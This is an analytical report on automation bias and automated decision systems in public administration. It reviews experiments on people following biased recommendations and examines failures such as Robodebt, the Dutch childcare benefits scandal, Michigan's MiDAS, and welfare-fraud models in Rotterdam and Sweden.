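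These participants had nothing to lose by following the advice, though. Independent raters had judged the four good candidates about equally qualified, so nothing in the résumés contradicted the AI, and the researchers paid everyone the same amount whatever they chose. People who cannot separate two candidates may reasonably follow a recommendation. In the benefits office, by contrast, the payslip shows that the flag is wrong. The European professionals did have something to lose, and they received an explicit warning, which may partly explain why they followed advice so much less often.

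Choices that seem reasonable one at a time can add up to discrimination, and reviewers may not notice. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, asked 294 people to choose between pairs of job candidates, first alone, then with an AI that favoured one gender, then alone again. Participants followed the AI 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only 8 of the 294 detected the gender bias.

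In the final round, when the AI was gone, participants who had seen only its recommendations still leaned in the direction of its bias. Those who had also seen explanations of what change in a rejected candidate's qualifications would have changed the recommendation leaned the opposite way. After an office withdraws a biased program, its staff's decisions may therefore still show some of the program's bias for a time, or overcorrect for it.

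In the University of Washington experiment, even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were sometimes influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether participants showed less bias if they took an implicit association test before screening résumés rather than afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, such as a racial group and high status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. The University of Washington's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reports that bias "dropped 13%" among those who took the test first.

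The paper supports a weaker claim. Taking the test first changed the overall relation between a job's status and the race of the candidates people favoured (p = 0.006). But no difference between particular conditions was statistically significant, and the 13% figure describes a trend. People's test scores did not help predict their choices, and the analysis did not find that taking the test changed how closely they followed the AI. At best, it made them slightly less inclined to match race to status, which would help counter their own stereotypes but have little effect on their response to a program's.

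### Judges and risk scores

Courts provided some of the earliest field evidence. In several American states, judges receive a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, which they are free to disregard. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the scores kept far fewer people out of jail in Kentucky than reformers had expected. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, attribute such disappointing results largely to wide differences in how judges followed the scores.

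Officials' freedom to override recommendations could widen racial gaps. Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black, as selective adherence predicts. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also linked uneven compliance to a wider gap between Black and white defendants. In a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public made predictions that were less accurate than the risk scores they saw, and they used the scores in ways that increased the racial disparity.

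Albright found a second cause, which is that judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. If judges in a whiter county release nearly everyone with a low score, while judges in another county ignore the scores and jail half of the low-scoring defendants, white defendants will benefit more overall even if each judge treats Black and white defendants identically. A benefits agency could produce the same pattern if its offices in poorer districts had less time to review flags.

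### Child protection in Allegheny County

Few offices publish how often their staff override a program, and fewer know when the program was wrong. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania knew both because of a computer fault. Workers on its child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with public services. The tool labelled a case a "mandatory" investigation if the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough. Workers could still close such a case, but only with a supervisor's approval.

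De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova analysed decisions up to the end of 2017, excluding cases where the law or an open investigation had already determined the decision. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory label and departed from the label in the rest.

The fault had corrupted some scores, often by recording parts of a family's history as zero. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been. Workers still investigated 57% of the cases whose mandatory label was a mistake, though they overrode these labels more often than labels in general.

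The wrong label led to an investigation for at most 57% of the wrongly labelled families. The true figure could be much lower, because no one knows how many would have been investigated without the label. Some of the investigations may also have been necessary. A wrong label meant only that the correct score fell below the threshold. Many of the errors were small, and a family just below the threshold might have needed a visit anyway.

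Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, since investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited in this range, compared with 15% of the others. When a case should have carried a mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate whether the displayed risk was correct or more than 12 points too low, so they made few omission errors.

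The hotline workers showed no such skill with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and do not settle on a cause. Perhaps hotline workers fear missing an abused child more than sending an investigator to a safe home. The researchers also describe a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Officials in both places seem to have resisted errors in one direction more than the other, whoever the errors affected. In a benefits office, a caseworker who worries most about missing fraud may likewise check a low risk score carefully but accept a high one.

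The Allegheny data show no clear sign of selective adherence by race or class. After the county introduced the tool, investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that should have carried a mandatory label, the investigation rate rose for both groups, a little more for white children, and the rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. These are office-wide averages, so individual workers could still have been selective in opposite directions.

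These workers could disagree more easily because they could hear what the caller had alleged, could look up the family's correct records themselves, and had done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, since they might never learn to read the records for themselves.

### A score that people used without following it

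A randomised trial in Colorado shows why agreement with a program is a poor measure of its influence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a child-protection agency where teams of about five people decide together which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see a risk score for some randomly chosen families but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score summarised a family's history but took no account of the new allegation, which the teams heard before seeing the score. They could ignore the score without a supervisor's approval.

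The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but they investigated children with high scores no more often than when the score was hidden. An auditor who checked only whether high scores led to investigations would conclude that the tool had no effect.

The children's hospital records suggest otherwise. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A broader index of harm, combining six kinds of hospital visit, was also slightly lower (p = 0.046). The agency carried out about as many investigations as before, but more of them involved children in danger. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that the summary saved people from searching through old files and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family.

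The score may also have counteracted a stereotype. Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk when teams could not see the score, but about equally likely when they could. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23, so the true effect could be far smaller. Still, the teams seem to have accepted low scores that contradicted their suspicions, which is evidence against the fear that officials accept a score only when it confirms what they already suspect.

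### Caseload, targets and the cost of disagreeing

The Colorado teams discussed each family until they agreed. A caseworker with thirty files and four hours cannot do that. If she needs two minutes to confirm a flag and twenty to check one properly, she can check ten files and must confirm the other twenty unread. If three of the thirty flags are wrong and she chooses which files to check at random, she will find one wrong flag on average. Her override rate will be about 3%, even though she corrects every mistake in the files she checks. She misses the other two false debts because she lacks time, and being more sceptical of the program would not let her find them without leaving other files undone.

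An official who checks only some flags is unlikely to pick them at random. She will probably check the ones that surprise her, which may depend on what she thinks of the claimants. If a flag against a retired teacher seems odd to her and one against a recent immigrant does not, she will open the teacher's payslip but not the immigrant's. Her choice of what to check would then be a form of selective adherence. The Dutch experiments could not detect this because they showed every participant the contrary evidence.

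Targets can also discourage overrides. An office that counts closed files penalises anyone who spends twenty minutes on one. In an office that counts recovered debts, an override both takes time and lowers the total. Reviewers may accept such priorities even when they have doubts. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they often put company interests before fairness. Only 13 volunteers took part, so this is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

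Allegheny County's approval rule also made disagreement more work than agreement. The rule has a purpose, since a child could die if a dangerous case is closed. Among cases that deserved the label, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. The data don't show how much of this rise came from the information in the score and how much from the approval rule. Workers still rejected a third of the labels, which suggests that such a rule doesn't necessarily stop people who have the evidence and are used to judging it from disagreeing.

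### What an override rate can show

An override rate mixes corrected mistakes with newly made ones:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that reviewers reject) + (share of outputs that are right × share of those that reviewers reject)

Suppose reviewers in two offices never reject a correct flag. In the first office, 2% of flags are wrong and reviewers reject all of them. In the second, 20% are wrong and reviewers reject one in ten of those. Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but the first leaves nobody with a false debt, while in the second, 18 of every 100 flags are false and survive review. A 2% override rate therefore does not prove that reviewers have automation bias or that the program is accurate.

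A high rejection rate is also hard to interpret. Reviewers who reject a third of all flags may be catching a bad program's errors, or they may be dismissing good advice, as the European professionals did.

An office can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes only if it knows which outputs were wrong. Allegheny County could identify some of them because its program malfunctioned and researchers could reconstruct the correct scores. Without such a malfunction, an office would need someone who cannot see the program's output to decide a sample of files again, including files where reviewers had confirmed the output. It would also have to compare the results by group. The automatic and selective reviewers described at the start both corrected 80 of 200 false flags, and only a breakdown by place of birth would show that one office left 60 people born abroad with a false debt and the other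 left 80.

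## What happened when automated decisions went wrong?

Offices rarely learn which of their software's outputs were wrong. In a few cases, courts, auditors, journalists and claimants have found out, and the records show what the system calculated, who could have stopped it and what harm the mistakes caused. In most of these cases, no official was assigned to check each decision, so automation bias explains less of the harm than one might expect.

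### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. A program compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the annual figure was higher and the person supplied no payslips, the program treated that income as if the person had earned it in equal amounts every fortnight.

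Suppose someone earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They earned A$16,900 over the year, which averages A$650 a fortnight. They truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the averaging makes it look as if they hid A$650 each fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the program will calculate an overpayment of A$250 a fortnight, or A$3,250 in total, although the person was never overpaid.

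Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. It can also understate real overpayments. If the same person had worked during the 13 fortnights on benefits and concealed the income, the program would have detected only half of it.

Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, citing the public inquiry's 2023 report. The government had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion, about A$3,300 per person, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the total to A$2.4 billion. Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

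Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between the two records as a reason to investigate, for example by asking the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, claimants had to do this work themselves, finding payslips that were sometimes years old and entering the figures on a website. Carney counts this reversal of the burden of proof and the averaging itself among the scheme's legal faults. The departments already held data showing that many claimants had unstable incomes.

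Automation bias in reviewers explains little of this, because the scheme had largely removed human reviewers. Some victims may themselves have deferred to the system, paying because they assumed that a government computer must be right. Even an official who was sceptical of computers would have confirmed the debts if told to accept the average as proof.

The inquiry found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. Carney, then a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. These rulings were not published and settled only the individual's case, so the government could cancel one person's debt and keep using the method on everyone else. It gave way in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

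### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed, often tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model trained on past applications to estimate the risk that a new one was incorrect. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these staff were not told why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so a parent without Dutch citizenship could be checked when a Dutch parent with the same finances was not. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

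Under a rule that the tax office applied until 2019, parents who were checked could lose their entire childcare benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the bill. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year and the benefit covered €10,000. A parent who could prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000 had to return all €10,000. If the tax office also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused her an affordable payment plan.

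Automation bias could have affected the caseworkers. A caseworker who is told only that a file is "high risk", and not why, can't check the reason against the documents and may read a missing signature as a sign of fraud. But no one has measured how often caseworkers would have cleared the same parents without seeing a score. The caseworkers may also have been right about the missing signature or the €500. In those cases, the families lost their savings because of the repayment rule, which would have been just as harsh if officials had picked files at random.

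Many cases began with a special anti-fraud team, not with the model. The team investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 parents who had used one agency. The same year, a legal adviser inside the tax office warned that the office had acted unlawfully, but her superiors did not act. Parents, their lawyers, two journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the matter.

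In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. The committee also blamed parliament, which had passed the strict law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the tax office's reading of it for years. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester on why safeguards against automated welfare decisions fail. The reasons include secrecy about the systems, complicated appeals, political pressure to attach strict conditions to benefits, and a lack of legal aid.

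### Michigan and Arkansas

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to find fraudulent benefit claims. It could accuse a claimant, decide the case and start collecting the money without any official reading the file. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described allegations that the program made much the same mistake as Robodebt by spreading a person's earnings over three months. Someone who had worked for the first half of that period and truthfully reported no income in the second half would appear to have lied.

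The system sent claimants a questionnaire and gave them ten days to answer. Many never saw it, because it went to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. MiDAS treated silence as an admission of fraud. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest, so a false debt of US$1,000 became a demand for at least US$5,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

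After lawsuits and a critical state audit, the agency reviewed its fraud decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. The results allow a rare comparison:

| How the agency decided | Cases | Wrong | Approximate number of false findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The human reviewers may have stopped many false accusations, but the table can't show how many, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. It does show that staff took part in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud. Some staff probably deferred to the program. Others may have had no payroll records to compare with its figures, or may have completed only a minor step in the process. The agency's figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

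In Arkansas, disabled people can have a carer visit them at home instead of moving into a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgment to set the weekly hours of care. The state then had an algorithm calculate the hours from the nurse's assessment, and she could not change the result. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, 2018) describes a woman with cerebral palsy whose hours fell from 56 to 32 a week.

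Legal aid lawyers sued and, through questioning in court, found that the software did not properly account for cerebral palsy and had produced wrong results for hundreds of people. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the system for the plaintiffs, citing evidence that they had gone without food and sat in soiled clothes. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

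The nurses could see that a person needed more help, so they had the evidence a reviewer needs to dispute an automated decision. Because they lacked the authority to act on it, training them to be more sceptical of computers would have changed nothing.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults of working age with little or no income. About eight million people receive R370 (US$23) a month. The South African Social Security Agency vets applicants by computer. It searches tax, student aid and unemployment insurance databases for signs of other income, and checks with banks each month how much money went into each applicant's account. Applicants who received more than R624 that month do not qualify.

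The bank check counts deposits regardless of their purpose. allAfrica's *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral, spends it on the funeral and then has an application rejected. The check can also count the same money twice. If a mother receives R700 and transfers it to her son to buy food for the household, both accounts show R700 and both people appear too well off to qualify.

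In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared this vetting unconstitutional, along with several other rules for the grant. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) noted that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. A person could lose the grant because a database still listed an old job or course of study. The judge called the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable, and rejected the government's argument that applicants should keep its databases up to date.

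An appeal could not correct these errors either. Applicants had to appeal online and could not submit evidence they had left out of their application. The person in the funeral example could not have sent in the undertaker's invoice. At the High Court, the government conceded that this process was too narrow.

The number of people wrongly refused is uncertain. The organisations that brought the case relied on a 2021 report by a university research unit and the National Treasury, which suggested that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%, were being falsely rejected. This is a rough estimate for an early version of the grant, based on the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people move in and out of work. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations now put the database error rate at 33% and say that officials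 reject 99% of appeals. An appeal rejection rate that high could mean that nearly all the refusals were right, or that the appeal body could look only at the information that had produced them.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, mostly because fewer people applied. The government had cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and, at the same time, made everyone apply again under the new rules. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, but the share approved stayed at 69%. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drastic reduction in successful applications to the new digital process. The fall is weaker evidence against the software than it seems, though some of the people who did not apply may have had no phone or internet access.

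Automation bias cannot explain the refusals, since no official reviewed them. It is also a poor explanation of why the government kept the checks, because the government knew the system made mistakes. Twala noted that the agency's own reports had called the bank check a "blunt instrument", and concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

The government disputes that motive and appealed. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury's lawyer defended the checks as protection against fraud and said that "some compromises have to be made". He said the changes the organisations wanted would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, mostly because they would raise the grant and the income limit. The social security agency's lawyer acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly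 exclude people, but said that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis" because about 15 million people are on the system.

The government is right that staff could not read every file. If each check took five minutes, checking 15 million files a month would take 1.25 million hours, the work of more than 8,000 full-time staff. But staff could check only the refusals that people dispute. In March 2023 the agency refused about 5.7 million of 14 million applications. If one in ten refused applicants disputed the decision, five-minute checks would need about 320 staff. Many disputes would take longer, but the agency could probably review them without abandoning automation.

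The High Court went further than requiring such reviews and struck down the rules that authorise the database and bank checks. That would leave the agency with the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire until the government wrote new rules. The organisations had also proposed a narrower order, under which the agency would ignore the bank results until it had fixed the faults.

By 25 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled on the SRD grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and says it cannot finish its plan for a permanent replacement before the judgment.

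### Aged care and disability in Australia

Two years after the Robodebt inquiry reported, Australia introduced another automated system that officials could not overrule. The Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much government-funded help older people receive at home. An assessor visits the person and enters answers about their health and daily life. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding, and another decides how urgently the person needs it. Neither algorithm has to learn from data. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as "rules-based", meaning that people wrote the rules that turn the answers into a funding level.

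Assessors cannot change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. They had expected to be able to, but lost the power without public consultation when the Support at Home programme began in November 2025, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026). The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to remove the power well before then, in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

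The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in October 2026 that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), a summary of the report, says that the public could not tell how an assessor's answers produced a result, and that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations. One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and access to the algorithms, and the other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

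The department's defence is that funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because when Kentucky's judges were free to override risk scores, they did so more often against Black defendants. Assessors who could override the tool might likewise be more generous to articulate people with persistent families. But consistency does not make a classification accurate. A tool that consistently underestimated the needs of people with early dementia would leave all of them with too little help.

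The department also blames wrong results on the answers assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Some errors probably begin there. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* says the assessment combines 11 separate instruments, each with its own error rate. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. Many of those errors would be too small to affect the funding level, and some would cancel out. Still, an assessor who could override the result could correct for errors in either her answers or the algorithm.

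Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong, and the Ombudsman did not test its clinical accuracy. Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people, reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so 59% of the reviews that reached a decision went in the applicant's favour. That figure is a poor guide to the error rate among everyone assessed, because people who seek a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result, and applicants withdrew another 215 cases.

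Aged Care Guide also reports evidence to the Senate that the government never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. The department points to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the funding algorithm. Both accounts could be true, because testing the questions is different from testing the classifications based on the answers. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

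The harm is also hard to separate from other problems in the programme. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among several features that are "all too often accelerating decline". A frail person who waits months for a service and then receives too little may end up in hospital, but neither the hospital nor the family can tell how many of the lost days were due to the algorithm.

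The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The opposition has introduced a bill to restore the override. In November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). So far the government has only planned a review route for exceptional circumstances, starting in January 2027, and commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

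The government also plans to use an algorithm to set funding under the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reported in September that nobody had validated the algorithm and that the medical devices regulator had not approved it. In an earlier article, *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (2026), Weisenberger argued that the overhaul would remove people from the process. Weisenberger is a critic of the plan, and the system is not yet in use, so it has no record of errors to examine. The aged-care dispute suggests checking whether the final rules let the official who approves a person's funding depart from the calculated amount.

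### What caused the failures?

Automation bias is a likely cause only if an attentive official with the same information, time and powers would have stopped the wrong decision. In most of these cases, such an official would not have stopped it.

| Case | Could an official stop a wrong decision? | Main causes | Role of automation bias in reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Rarely | Unlawful averaging, removal of reviewers, ignored warnings | Little |
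| Dutch childcare benefits | Sometimes | Harsh repayment rule, discriminatory selection, ignored warnings | Possible, but unmeasured |
| Michigan, computer alone | No | Removal of reviewers, faulty inferences about income | None |
| Michigan, with staff | Perhaps | Faulty inferences that staff did not correct | Plausible |
| Arkansas home care | No | Removal of the nurse's discretion, faulty software | None |
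| South African grant | Not before refusal | Outdated data, a rule that counted any deposit as income | None |
| Australian aged care | No | Removal of the override; accuracy unknown | None |

These failures had different causes and needed different fixes. Better data would have helped South Africans whose old jobs were still in a database, but it would not have fixed Robodebt, which could produce a false debt from accurate annual income figures. Restoring the nurses' discretion would have helped in Arkansas. In the Netherlands, giving caseworkers more discretion might have spared some families, but as long as the courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule, an official who followed it would still have demanded the €10,000.

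Causes can also combine, as when Robodebt automated an unlawful rule. Such a rule does limited damage when an official applies it to a few files a week, because claimants and lawyers have time to object. Robodebt's designers removed most of the labour from raising a debt, so the same mistake reached half a million people. Spending 20 minutes checking each of the 794,000 debts would have taken about 265,000 hours, or roughly 150 people working full-time for a year. Those reviewers would have cost a tiny fraction of the A$1.751 billion that the government had to repay or cancel, but they would have helped only if they had been free to reject the income average.

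It is harder to say whether the leaders who ignored warnings had automation bias. Ministers who announced the calculated debts as savings may have believed the figures, but they also had reasons to want them to be true. Managers who ignored warnings might have done the same if a profitable scheme had been run on paper. In South Africa, the judge attributed the government's decision to its wish to spend less. If that is right, better training about the limits of computers would not have changed the decision.

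The Michigan cases that involved human officials are the most likely to include the kind of deference that experiments measure, and records of those cases would be the most useful. An investigator would need to know what each official saw on the screen, including whether payroll records were shown, and whether the official could clear the claimant without a supervisor's permission. Public accounts of automated failures usually report the number of wrong decisions but not these details.

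Automation bias could become a larger problem in Australian aged care if Parliament lets assessors override the assessment tool again. About 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, so assessors will be under pressure to accept the tool's result, especially if overriding it requires a written justification.

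## Why does the same system harm some groups more?

A program can apply the same rules to every file and still leave many more false debts in one group than in another. Its error rate is only part of the reason. The harm to a group depends on five factors, which multiply:

harm = people exposed × share wrongly flagged × share of wrong flags that reviewers miss × share of the remainder that appeals never correct × loss from each wrongful decision

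Suppose a benefits office runs a program on 10,000 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong flags | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| Left after review | 100 (reviewers catch 50%) | 280 (reviewers catch 30%) |
| Left after appeals | 50 (appeals correct 50%) | 224 (appeals correct 20%) |

The program is wrong twice as often about group B, but group B ends up with about four and a half times as many wrongful decisions. An auditor who tested only the program would miss more than half of that gap. If each false debt also does twice as much damage in group B, because fewer of its members have savings, group B suffers about nine times as much harm.

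Correcting more of the program's wrong flags against group B may be more effective than fixing the program. If the office corrected group B's wrong flags as often as group A's, without changing the program, 100 wrongful decisions would stand, compared with 112 if engineers halved group B's error rate.

The factors can also affect one another. Reviewers who associate group B with fraud may miss more of the wrong flags on its members through selective adherence. Engineers may then use these uncorrected decisions to train the next version of the program. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar risk in policing. If police watch an immigrant neighbourhood more closely, they will record more crime there even if its true crime rate is average, and a program trained on those records will rate immigrants as more likely to commit crime.

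### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

A reviewer who sees "high risk" on a file may assume that the claimant is probably guilty. When fraud is rare, that assumption is usually wrong, even if the program is accurate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and a program detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest claimants. It will flag 90 of the 100 fraudsters and 495 of the 9,900 honest claimants, so only about 15% of the people it flags are guilty.

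A reviewer who confirms every flag would accuse 495 honest people along with 90 fraudsters. Even a reviewer who clears nine in ten of the honest people, and none of the guilty, would leave about 50 honest people among the 140 accused. A flag raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to open the file but not to stop someone's payments.

Official estimates of fraud are mostly low. Pulitzer Center reports 0.39% of benefit spending in France and 0.2% in the Netherlands. In Britain the figure is 2.2%, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). For Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives 6.8%. These are shares of money, not of people, so they cannot be used directly in the calculation above.

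Mistakes are far more common than fraud. When Sweden's social insurance agency checked a random sample of applications for one benefit, it found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. If 20% of claimants in the example had made a mistake, and the program looked for mistakes with the same accuracy, 82% of its flags would be right. So a flag can be strong evidence of an error on the form but weak evidence that the claimant lied.

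Officials can easily confuse mistakes with fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains that the Swedish agency counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud in its estimates, without investigating intent. Nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes met that definition, but just over 6% would have if the threshold had been four days.

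Many checks find nothing wrong. In Britain, staff conduct Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit claims that the government considers at risk of being incorrect. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so four in five of those claimants were receiving the right amount.

### Who gets checked

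People who depend on benefits meet these systems more often than other people. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, quotes a British minister as saying that automation at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had handled 44.46 million claims. One tool gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score. Denmark's benefits agency can now search nine state databases, up from three, which cover people's homes, relationships, travel and citizenship, among other things.

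More data can help an agency correct mistakes, but it also creates more chances for records to conflict. Someone who had three short jobs last year and lived with two different relatives has more entries to compare than someone with one employer and one address, and any late or missing entry could look like concealment. Robodebt's averaging harmed people with irregular incomes for a related reason.

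Groups also differ in how often a program flags them wrongly. Audits in Rotterdam, Sweden and Britain each measured part of this difference.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and the data behind it. The model scored recipients using 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year, sometimes visiting their homes, where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

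The journalists made two copies of the data that differed in only one respect. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people scored above a high-risk threshold. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above it. When they changed all the variables for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the threshold as people with good Dutch. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above it as one with the opposite characteristics.

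Language can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for other information, such as ethnic origin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high risk because of their language. Rotterdam later agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

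The audit could not establish whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of its investigations. People who read Dutch poorly may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms. If so, the model was partly detecting real errors, though clearer forms might have prevented them.

The city's own evaluation, however, found the model only 50% better than random selection. About 21% of recipients in a random sample had broken some rule, deliberately or not, so roughly 32% of the people the model selected would have done so. The other two-thirds would have been investigated despite having broken no rule.

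The model's scores were probably especially unreliable for young people. Age affected the scores more than anything else, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The model had too few examples to learn which young people were likely to have broken a rule.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

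The Swedish audit had the information that the Rotterdam audit lacked. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017 into parents who had claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. A model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random cases made it possible to estimate how often each group really made mistakes.

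| Group | Compared with | How much likelier the model was to select them | How much likelier it was to select those who had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| No university degree | University degree | Over 3.3 times | Over 3 times |
| Below-median income | Above-median income | 3 times | Over 3 times |

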